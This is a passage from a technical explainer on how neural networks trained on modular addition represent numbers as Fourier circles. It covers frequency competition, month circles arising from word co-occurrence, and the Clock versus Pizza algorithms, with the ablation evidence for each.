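The network as a whole uses every frequency because a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost as high a logit as the right one. The neurons of frequency k together add cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the logit of answer c. This term is 1 for the right answer and nearly 1 for the wrong answers closest to it on the circle. Adding all (p − 1)/2 frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer a logit of (p − 1)/2 and every wrong answer a logit of −1/2.

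Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 71. With the squared activation and a penalty on the L2,3 norm, a single frequency accounted for almost all of each neuron's input weights, as the theorem predicts. With ReLU and a penalty on the squared weights, a setup the theorem does not cover, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90 percent.

The theorem shows that waves give the largest margin, but other solutions exist. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each question. It answers every question correctly without concentrating on any frequency, but its margin is smaller. The theorem also assumes that the network has seen the complete table, so it does not address generalisation to unseen pairs. It applies to the best possible network as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, and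 gradient descent may not reach that network.

Even when every neuron follows a perfect wave, the tokens may not form a visible circle. If all frequencies are equally strong and their phases are evenly spread, the dot product of two token embeddings is the same sum of cosines as above. It has one value for a token with itself and another for every pair of different tokens, so all the tokens are equally far apart, as they were in the one-hot input. A heatmap would show no bands, and PCA would find no preferred plane. The circles seen in transformers depend on the network keeping only a few frequencies, or making some much stronger than others, and the theorem does not explain why this happens.

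### How frequencies compete during training

Later work studies how the frequencies develop during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard loss instead of the unusual L2,3 penalty. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The paper proves that the frequency with the greatest initial strength and the best-matched phases outgrows the others, so the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. In the experiments with p = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron ended with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes a related network in which the frequencies emerge one at a time.

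*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the Fourier waves from the statistics of the training data, whereas the analyses above begin by decomposing the weights into waves. In the complete table for modular addition, every answer is equally likely given a alone or b alone. Predicting the answer requires both, because for a given a, the answer is b shifted by a places. The matrices that perform these shifts are circulant, so they all have the same eigenvectors, which are the Fourier waves.

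While the weights are small, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others. With matched phases, Wang and colleagues' equation for one neuron becomes

dU_k/dt ≈ C·V_k·W_k − λU_k

where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. The equations for V_k and W_k have the same form. If all three strengths equal r, then r grows at the rate Cr² − λr, which is positive only when r is greater than λ/C. Weight decay removes frequencies that start below this threshold. Above it, growth accelerates, so a small head start becomes a large lead. In their experiments modulo 113, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew were concentrated in one frequency.

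Wang and colleagues also tested the theory on a task where it doesn't predict circles. For the bitwise operation XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the same calculation gives patterns of +1 and −1. In each pattern, a number's sign depends on whether a certain set of its bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The trained weights moved towards these patterns, which is better evidence for the theory than explaining a circle that researchers already knew about. However, the equations describe the dominant part of the gradient in a limited regime, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they hold throughout training.

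### Circles from word statistics

Language models place the months on a circle, which Karkada and colleagues trace to how often words occur near each other. If P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency with which i and j occur together, they define

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

The entry M_ij in the table M is 0 when words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they occur together three times as often. Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the table's strongest eigenvectors. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the size of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

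The key assumption is translation symmetry: M_ij depends only on the distance between the two words in time or space. For months, this distance wraps around from December to January, so their part of the table is circulant and, by the argument in the first section, they lie on circles. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the assumption on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average value for each interval predicted the values for individual pairs of months with an R² of 0.87. The first four principal components matched the predicted circles with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

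Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. For the months of the year, the variance of the circle with frequency n is then proportional to 1/(1 + (πσn)²), where a larger σ means a slower fall-off. Frequency 1 always has the most variance, so the first two principal components show the months in calendar order.

Historical years have two ends, so their components are waves whose frequencies are not whole numbers. Plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve. The first two form an open arc, much like the horseshoe that Diaconis and colleagues derived from a similar exponential. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia followed these curves for the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about them break the symmetry. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes for months and years in the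 inner layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, although their proofs cover only word embeddings.

The month circle can form without direct evidence about pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries of the table to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The months plus ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the months plus the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

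Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, the musical interval between two major or minor chords and whether they are of the same type largely determine how often they occur near each other. The chord embeddings form the circle of fifths, in which neighbouring chords of the same type are seven semitones apart. If the chords are numbered by semitone, this circle has frequency 5. A circle with a scrambled numerical order can therefore come from data alone, without training on arithmetic.

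### Reading an algorithm from each kind of circle

Storan and colleagues distinguish models trained on a group operation, such as modular addition, from models trained on data whose statistics happen to have a symmetry. The same circle in the embeddings supports different conclusions in the two cases.

In modular addition, the pairwise statistics are uniform, so they cannot produce a circle. The circle must come from the three-way relation between the two inputs and the answer. The embeddings were trained together with the later layers, using a loss that measures only how well the model predicts the correct sum. It is therefore reasonable to test the hypothesis that the model uses angles to add.

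In text, statistics on which pairs of words occur together are enough to produce the month circle. It forms even in word-embedding models that have no later layers, so finding it in a language model is not evidence that the model adds months by rotation. Before drawing conclusions about an algorithm, a researcher can calculate the co-occurrence table and check whether it already predicts the shape. Retraining from different random starting weights may also help, because a circle fixed by the data should return with the same frequency, whereas the frequencies a model keeps in modular addition depend partly on chance.

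*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines what the language model Llama-3.1-8B does with its month circle. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, although it could have rotated halfway round the circle. The addition uses periodic features, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 12.

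The evidence comes from experiments in which Feucht and colleagues moved the part of the model's internal state that carries the sum from one question to another. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from a question about the month six months after August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but moving their sums into addition problems produced different numbers. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, the two sums would have ended at the same point.

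## From the circle to an algorithm: evidence in the weights

A network trained on modular addition could use the circles in its embeddings to add angles. Nanda and colleagues tested this idea by working through every layer of their transformer for addition modulo 113. The clue was the Fourier spectrum of the embedding matrix, where only frequencies 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52 had appreciable size. A PCA plot would not have suggested the idea, because this network's first two principal components have different frequencies and form no circle (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of the same work).

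The absence of the other fifty frequencies is informative because weight decay shrinks weights that the network does not need. A later layer could extract any wave even from random embeddings, but by the end of training almost every frequency had disappeared from the embeddings.

### The proposed algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication. For a frequency k, write w = 2πk/113. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and feedforward layers multiply these waves and combine the products:

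cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113. For 100 + 50, the candidate c = 37 gets this maximum because 150 − 37 = 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns around the circle.

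A candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores separates it from the right answer. If frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and this candidate scores about 1.4.

The embeddings cover only the easy part of this procedure. A matrix can look up a wave and add up products, because both operations are linear. Multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b requires a nonlinear step, and a plot of the embeddings cannot show whether the network performs it.

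### From neurons to logits

Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two weight matrices that follow the hidden layer to get one matrix W, which takes the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. (The network also has a path around the feedforward layer, but replacing its contribution with a constant left accuracy unchanged.) If the algorithm is right, W should be a sum of ten simple pieces, two for each frequency in use:

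W ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) u_kᵀ + sin(w_k c) v_kᵀ]

Here cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are columns with one entry for each candidate c, and u_k and v_k are lists of 512 weights, one per neuron. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the sum reproduces W with an error below 0.55 percent of W's norm. A matrix of this shape can have rank up to 113, but W is very nearly rank 10. Frequency 31 does not contribute significantly to W.

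This establishes how the network arranges the candidate answers, but not that it adds the inputs. To check that, Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto each u_k and v_k for every pair of inputs. For u_14 the result was mainly

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

which is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). The minus sign matters. With a plus sign, the same products would give cos(w(a − b)), and the network would be subtracting. The circles in the embeddings would suit either operation. For each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance.

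The last step was to compare the formula with the logits for all pairs and candidates, 113³ or about 1.44 million in total. A sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, with only five adjustable weights, explains 95 percent of their variance. This fit relates the inputs to the answer, which neither the embeddings nor the output matrix can do alone.

### How the network multiplies

Part of the multiplication happens in the attention layer. Each head at the equals sign divides nearly all its attention between a and b. The score it gives a number is a wave of one frequency, and the softmax function is close to a straight line over the range of scores that occurs. The weight on a is therefore approximately

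A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

This formula explains 98 to 99 percent of the variance in each head's attention.

The head multiplies A by a transformed embedding of a, and 1 − A by the same transformation of b. Suppose β is 0 and the transformed embedding is sin(wa). The head's output is then

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives −sin(w(a + b)), plus terms that depend on a alone or b alone. So a weighted average can produce one of the waves the algorithm needs, because the weights depend on the inputs.

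Two heads work roughly this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two attend at frequency 42 with opposite signs, so their products cancel and they pass on a stronger copy of the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and that these heads compensate.

The remaining products must come mainly from the hidden layer. A ReLU bends a sum of waves, which creates a product much as squaring a sum does. For example, ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) is roughly

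0.71 + 0.70(cos x + cos y) + 0.43 cos x cos y

Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85 percent of their variance explained by a constant, waves and products of waves at a single frequency. Nanda and Lieberum give the formula for one neuron at frequency 42. Its products can be rewritten as

36 sin(w(a + b)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b))

and it also contains large terms in a alone and b alone. This neuron thus mixes the sum with the difference and with each input separately. The output weights combine many neurons of the same frequency so that the unwanted terms largely cancel. This is the least settled part of the account: later work revised the description of the neurons and found that some networks with the same circles average the two embeddings instead of adding their angles.

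### Removing parts of the computation

A formula can fit a network's activity without describing what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss again.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the softmax with a straight line | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
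| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions that W uses | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |

Random guessing gives a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. This is the strongest result in the table. The improvements show that the discarded parts were not helping, but they are small in absolute terms because the original loss was already close to zero and the network already answered correctly.

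Removing frequencies from the logits one at a time supported the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

The same kind of test can track when the network starts to use the structure, which the appearance of a circle or a band in a heatmap cannot show. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits at each stage of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rose steadily from about epoch 1,400, so the network was coming to rely on those frequencies for pairs it had already memorised. Its loss on unseen pairs did not fall sharply until about epoch 9,400.

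### The unused sixth frequency

Frequency 31 is prominent in the embeddings, but it is not significant in the map from neurons to logits, and removing it from the logits does not hurt performance. Someone who inferred the algorithm from the embeddings alone would have wrongly included a sixth circle.

A network can use frequency 31 to compute its answers. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and two of them did.

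It is unclear why the circle survived. At the settings used, weight decay alone would shrink an unused component by a factor of more than 20,000 in 10,000 epochs, and the network trained for 40,000. The gradient of the training loss must therefore have counteracted the decay. The circle may have had a slight effect earlier in the network that the ablation did not test, since it removed frequency 31 from the logits and not from the embeddings. Nanda and Lieberum report an unexplained competition between frequencies 25 and 31 around epochs 12,000 to 14,000, and list the number of frequencies among their open questions.

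### How far the result generalises

The four additional networks each used three or four frequencies. In all of them, removing those frequencies made the network worse than chance, and removing all the others lowered the loss. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, the modulus and the amount of training data, and concluded that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The fit varied, however, and in a network trained on 80 percent of the pairs, two frequencies explained only 63.9 percent of the variance in the logits.

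Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, show the opposite mismatch from frequency 31. Waves in a + b − c explain 71 to 89 percent of the variance in their logits. But their embeddings are not concentrated in a few frequencies, so an analysis of the embeddings alone would probably have missed the algorithm.

In a later review of the post by Nanda and Lieberum, Nanda wrote that people often overrate the result. He valued it mainly as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and noted that even this small model had details they did not fully understand. He thought the techniques were very specific to modular addition and of little use on real models, though he hoped they might help explain how language models add. He also thought people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret.

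The method depends on knowing which waves to look for. For addition modulo a prime, these are waves over the numbers in their ordinary order, but other tasks need a different order.

### Circles under logarithms

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on sequences that each contain examples of a rule z = ax + by modulo 29. The network has to predict z for a new pair x, y without being told a and b. The embeddings of their two-layer networks form circles when the numbers are labelled by discrete logarithm.

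The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that gives that number when a fixed base is raised to it. The first section used the same relabelling to turn multiplication modulo 5 into addition. With base 27, the powers modulo 29, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 27, 4, 21, 16, 26, 6 and so on, so the logarithm of 6 is 6.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
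| Logarithm | 0 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 22 | 6 | 12 | 25 | 16 |

The logarithms of 2 and 3 are 15 and 19. They add up to 34, which is 6 modulo 28, and the logarithm of 2 × 3 = 6 is also 6. On a circle with 28 evenly spaced positions, 2 sits at 193° and 3 at 244°. Their angles add up to 437°, which is 77° after a full turn, and 6 sits at 77°. Multiplication is now the same kind of rotation as addition, but with 28 positions instead of 29 because zero has no logarithm.

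The choice of label is less arbitrary than the ten colourings of the exponentiation plot. If one of the twelve possible bases reveals a circle, they all do, because changing the base multiplies every logarithm by the same number modulo 28, which only changes the frequency.

Multiplication is also useful for the task. Suppose the hidden rule is z = 6x + 6y and the network is shown that (1, 2) gives 18. The new pair (3, 6) is three times the old one, so the answer is 3 × 18 = 54, or 25 modulo 29. The logarithms of 3 and 18 are 19 and 25, which add to 44, or 16 modulo 28, and 16 is the logarithm of the answer. He and colleagues found that after a single example, their networks answered correctly exactly when the new pair was a multiple of the old one.

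In the first three principal components, the embeddings form two circles, one for numbers with even logarithms and one for numbers with odd logarithms, with zero between them. He and colleagues do not know why the network makes this split. The split fits the Fourier description, since a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 is one of the waves on a cycle of 28.

The four-layer network in He et al. has no such structure in its embeddings. An attention head instead produces the structure from pairs of numbers, as a ring of smaller rings. A similar head appears in the two-layer networks, and its pattern deteriorates in networks trained on too few rules to handle new ones. This links the pattern to generalisation, but it is weaker evidence than an ablation. He et al. also found no clear sign in the feedforward layers of how the network adds the scaled examples together.

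### Separate classes for a composite modulus

When the modulus is not prime, logarithms no longer work for every entry in the multiplication table. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* examines a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Multiplying by 5 sends different numbers to the same result, so no single rotation can represent it for all 165 numbers.

The solution is to group the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. In a smaller example, modulo 15, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, as multiplying by 1 would. For instance, 6 × 9 = 54, which is 9 modulo 15. The powers of 3 run 3, 9, 12, 6 and then repeat, so 6, 3, 9 and 12 have logarithms 0, 1, 2 and 3. The logarithms of 9 and 12 add to 5, which is 1 modulo 4, the logarithm of 3. This matches the direct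 product, 9 × 12 = 108, which is 3 modulo 15.

There are eight such classes modulo 165. Some need several logarithms for each number. For example, each of the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165 needs three, on cycles of length 2, 4 and 10.

With the numbers in their usual order, the Fourier transform of the embeddings shows some bands, but they do not match the algebra. After the authors sorted the numbers into classes and ordered each class by logarithm, a few frequencies accounted for most of the variation.

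| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Main frequencies | Their share of the embeddings' variation | Share if spread evenly | Variance in logits explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 10% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 18% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 26% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 57% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 44% | 95.2% |

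The concentration is most striking in the large classes, where an even spread would give the main frequencies only a small share. The PCA plots, which show repeated curves, are only illustrative.

The last column comes from a test like the one for addition, which predicts the logits from the main frequencies of each class. It uses an inverse that exists within the class even when the number has none modulo 165. The predictions are weakest for the two largest classes, where the order in the embeddings is clearest, so something else must contribute to those logits. The test also compares only candidates within the correct class, so it doesn't show how the network chooses the class. One attention head follows the class boundaries and may help with that choice.

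The paper describes all its evidence as correlational and leaves ablations to future work. Some of these frequencies could matter as little to the answers as frequency 31 did in the addition network, and checking this would require removing them one by one.

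## Different algorithms proposed for the same circle

The waves and ablations in Nanda and colleagues' network pointed to one algorithm. Zhong and colleagues argued that a small change to the architecture can leave the circles in place but change how later layers use them. Their evidence came from two one-layer transformers for addition modulo 59, trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 pairs. Model B has ordinary attention, with weights that depend on the input. In Model A, every attention weight is fixed at the same value, so the attention layer can only add the transformed embeddings of a and b. Both models answer every question correctly and have clear circles in their embeddings.

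Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model B adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and they named this algorithm the Clock. They concluded that Model A uses another algorithm, the Pizza. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two models.)

### From the midpoint to the answer

Take a single circle of frequency k and write w = 2πk/59. The Clock multiplies waves in a by waves in b to reach the point at angle w(a + b), then compares it with each candidate c at angle wc:

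Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza starts by averaging the two embeddings. Their midpoint is

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, at different distances and sometimes on opposite sides (see the section on why circles form). The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, so 59 answers give 118 slices. The network has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

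It can do so by doubling the angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). Doubling also merges opposite slices, because directions 180° apart become 360° apart. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values come close to doing this:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. If x and y are the coordinates of the midpoint, then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

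The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The output layer combines the two with cos(wc) and sin(wc):

Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The Pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, which constant attention cannot do.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that a network that adds the embeddings cannot avoid the extra factor cos(w(a − b)/2), because every sum of waves in a and waves in b that is symmetric in a and b contains it. They therefore define the Pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits rather than by a particular arrangement of neurons.

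### Opposite points

On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre of the face, but the first pair adds to 8 and the second to 10. No later layer can distinguish the two sums from the midpoint alone.

With 59 numbers, some pairs are nearly opposite on the circle, but none are exactly opposite. At frequency 3, numbers that differ by 10 are 183° apart, and the factor in the Pizza logit falls to 0.03. The right answer still has the highest logit, but only by a tiny margin.

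Using several circles reduces the problem, because different pairs of numbers are opposite each other on each circle. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 3, 15 and 17. For numbers that differ by 10, the factors are 0.03, 0.13 and 0.93, so the model can still pick out the answer using the circle of frequency 17.

### Gradients and correct logits

To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity uses the gradients of a logit Q_abc with respect to the two embeddings, which are the directions in which a small change to each embedding raises the logit fastest. It is the average cosine between them:

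s = average of cos(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

In the Pizza algorithm, the logit depends only on the sum E_a + E_b, so its gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are identical and s = 1. In the Clock algorithm, the gradient with respect to E_a points at angle w(c − b) and the gradient with respect to E_b at angle w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs (a, b).

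On 100 random combinations of a, b and c, Model A scored 99.37 percent and Model B scored 33.36 percent. Model A's score is weak evidence because constant attention almost guarantees it. Model B's score rules out simple addition of the embeddings, but it is well above the ideal Clock's score of 0.

Distance irrelevance uses only L(a, b), the logit of the correct answer. For each difference d, take the standard deviation of L over the pairs with a − b = d. Average these over all d, then divide by the standard deviation over all pairs:

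q = average over d of std(L | a − b = d) / std(L)

L depends only on the difference a − b in an ideal Pizza, so q = 0, whereas in an ideal Clock L is the same for every pair and q is undefined (0/0). A real Clock's q therefore reflects its imperfections, such as logits that vary with a + b. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues consider values up to 0.4 typical of the Pizza and higher values typical of the Clock.

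### Isolating a circle

Zhong and colleagues then deleted everything from the embeddings except one pair of principal components, which in these two networks contains one circle. They call this circle isolation.

With only its first circle, Model A answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

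| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first six principal components (three circles) | 91.4% | 100% |

When each of Model A's three main circles is isolated, the Pizza formula explains about 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explains about 75 percent. The two formulas differ only by a factor that depends on a − b, so even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, a rescaled Clock formula would explain 8/π², or about 81 percent, of their variance. The 75 percent figure therefore does not mean that three-quarters of Model A's computation follows the Clock algorithm.

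The most direct evidence comes from the weights of a simpler network that adds the embeddings and has no attention. Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden neurons that contribute noticeably for this network's first circle. When they fed points at angle t on the unit circle through these neurons and their output weights, the result was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the angle.

### Circles that correct other circles

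Model A is the network from the first section with six clear circles. Zhong and colleagues explain three of these as accompanying circles, each at twice the frequency of a main circle. For example, numbers that differ by 10 are nearly opposite each other on the circle at frequency 3, but only 6° apart on the circle at frequency 6.

If w still refers to the main circle, the midpoint of two numbers on the accompanying circle is

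cos(w(a − b)) · (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b)))

Its direction is already at the full angle w(a + b), so no doubling is needed. The output layer subtracts this midpoint's match with candidate c, which contributes

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

The contribution favours the right answer when the inputs are opposite and w(a − b) is 180°, which is where the main circle fails, but it counts against the right answer when the inputs are equal. In Model A, this formula explains 97 to 98 percent of the variance in the logits after an accompanying circle is isolated.

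The design of the accompanying circles partly explains why they reach only 16.7 percent accuracy alone, since each one counts against the right answer for about half of all differences. Better evidence that they matter little is that accuracy only falls from 100 to 99.7 percent without them, or by about ten of the 3,481 questions. (This 99.7 percent is for the three main circles, whereas the 91.4 percent in the table is for the first six principal components. The paper does not reconcile the two figures. The first six components may not match the main circles exactly.)

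These circles seem to matter more early in training. Removing a similar circle from a network with constant attention, 600 epochs into training, cut accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying circles form to compensate for the weaknesses of the main ones, and that weight decay later removes their role in the computation but leaves them visible in the embeddings.

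An accompanying circle acts on the logits at half its own frequency, so a search for its own frequency in the logits would miss it. This might explain why frequency 31 seemed unused in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Frequency 31 is the double of 41, one of the network's main frequencies, because twice 41 is 82 and frequencies 82 and 31 give the same circle modulo 113. Their ablation removed frequency 31 from the logits, but an accompanying circle would have acted there at frequency 41. The match could be a coincidence, since five of the 51 other frequencies are also doubles of a main one. In 575-lab's network, frequencies 25 and 6 both faded late in training; 25 is the double of 44, but 6 is not the double of any surviving frequency. Deleting the circle of frequency 31 from the embeddings would test the idea.

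### How the hidden layer doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues mostly confirmed the doubling by running every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons achieve it. They trained 151 transformers with constant attention to add modulo 59. Each neuron receives a wave in w(a + b)/2 shifted by a phase φ, and its output weights follow a wave in wc. In the network they studied most closely, the phase of the output wave was almost exactly 2φ. This is the phase rule from Morwani and colleagues' theorem for the case where both inputs have the same phase.

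With many neurons whose phases are spread evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn of φ. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in a sum that approximates the integral, and |cos t| − |sin t| is a crude version of that sum with four neurons, at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In the main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron had the same main frequency in its inputs and outputs, and the errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies in those networks.

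When Yip and colleagues compared the complete logits with the two formulas, the Clock formula unexpectedly explained 98 percent of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86 percent, although these networks cannot multiply in their attention layer. They then split the ReLU into two terms, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. For the logits that come from the absolute value term alone, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula 85 percent.

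Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which contributes the same corrective term as an accompanying circle. With x = w(a − b), the Pizza factor |cos(x/2)| varies between 0 and 1, but the corrected factor |cos(x/2)| − 0.42 cos x stays between 0.42 and 0.72. With the corrected factor, the Clock formula would explain about 99 percent of the variance, close to what they measured.

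A network can average its embeddings and still produce logits that look like a Clock's. This weakens distance irrelevance as a test, since a high value may come from a well-corrected Pizza rather than a Clock. Model A's value may be low because of its training. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01, and the stronger decay could have removed most of the correction.

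### Between constant and ordinary attention

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two designs. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. Model A has α = 0 and Model B has α = 1. In one-layer networks of width 128, the two measures changed sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like values as α increased. In wider networks the change came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than the attention, which still assigns a single number to each token.

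The classification covers a minority of their networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers passed the circularity filter, whose weaknesses the section on projections described.

Networks with ordinary attention (α = 1) can also learn a Pizza. After several attempts with a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. In another network with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. They also suggest that a network may use the Clock algorithm on some of its circles and the Pizza algorithm on others.

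### One algorithm for combining frequencies

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, when a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders on division by those factors determine the number. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a residue class, and the two classes share only one number in that range.

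A prime modulus has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that each frequency instead supplies an approximate class, which they call an approximate coset. At frequency 15 modulo 59, neighbours on the circle differ by 4. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 also responds strongly to 4 and 55, a little less to 8 and 51, and so on along an arc. Other frequencies order the numbers differently, so only the right answer is near the middle of every arc.

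McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it draws m frequencies at random from those available for a modulus n. The right answer then leads every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a lead of about 16 percent of the maximum logit and a probability of one half, this simplifies to m > ln n, which is 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113. Real networks often use three to five frequencies. The derivation replaces cosines with parabolas, which overstates the lead, so the result is closer to an estimate than a guarantee. Still, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in feedforward networks with moduli up to 4,999 and transformers with moduli up to 4,013.

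They also examined individual neurons. In the first hidden layer, before the ReLU, most neurons in every architecture receive an input close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

with one frequency and two phases. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. Across much of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, replacing the first-layer inputs with fitted waves of this kind left accuracy at 100 percent. Nanda and colleagues had described their neurons with products of waves. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons after the ReLU, which turns a sum of waves into products.

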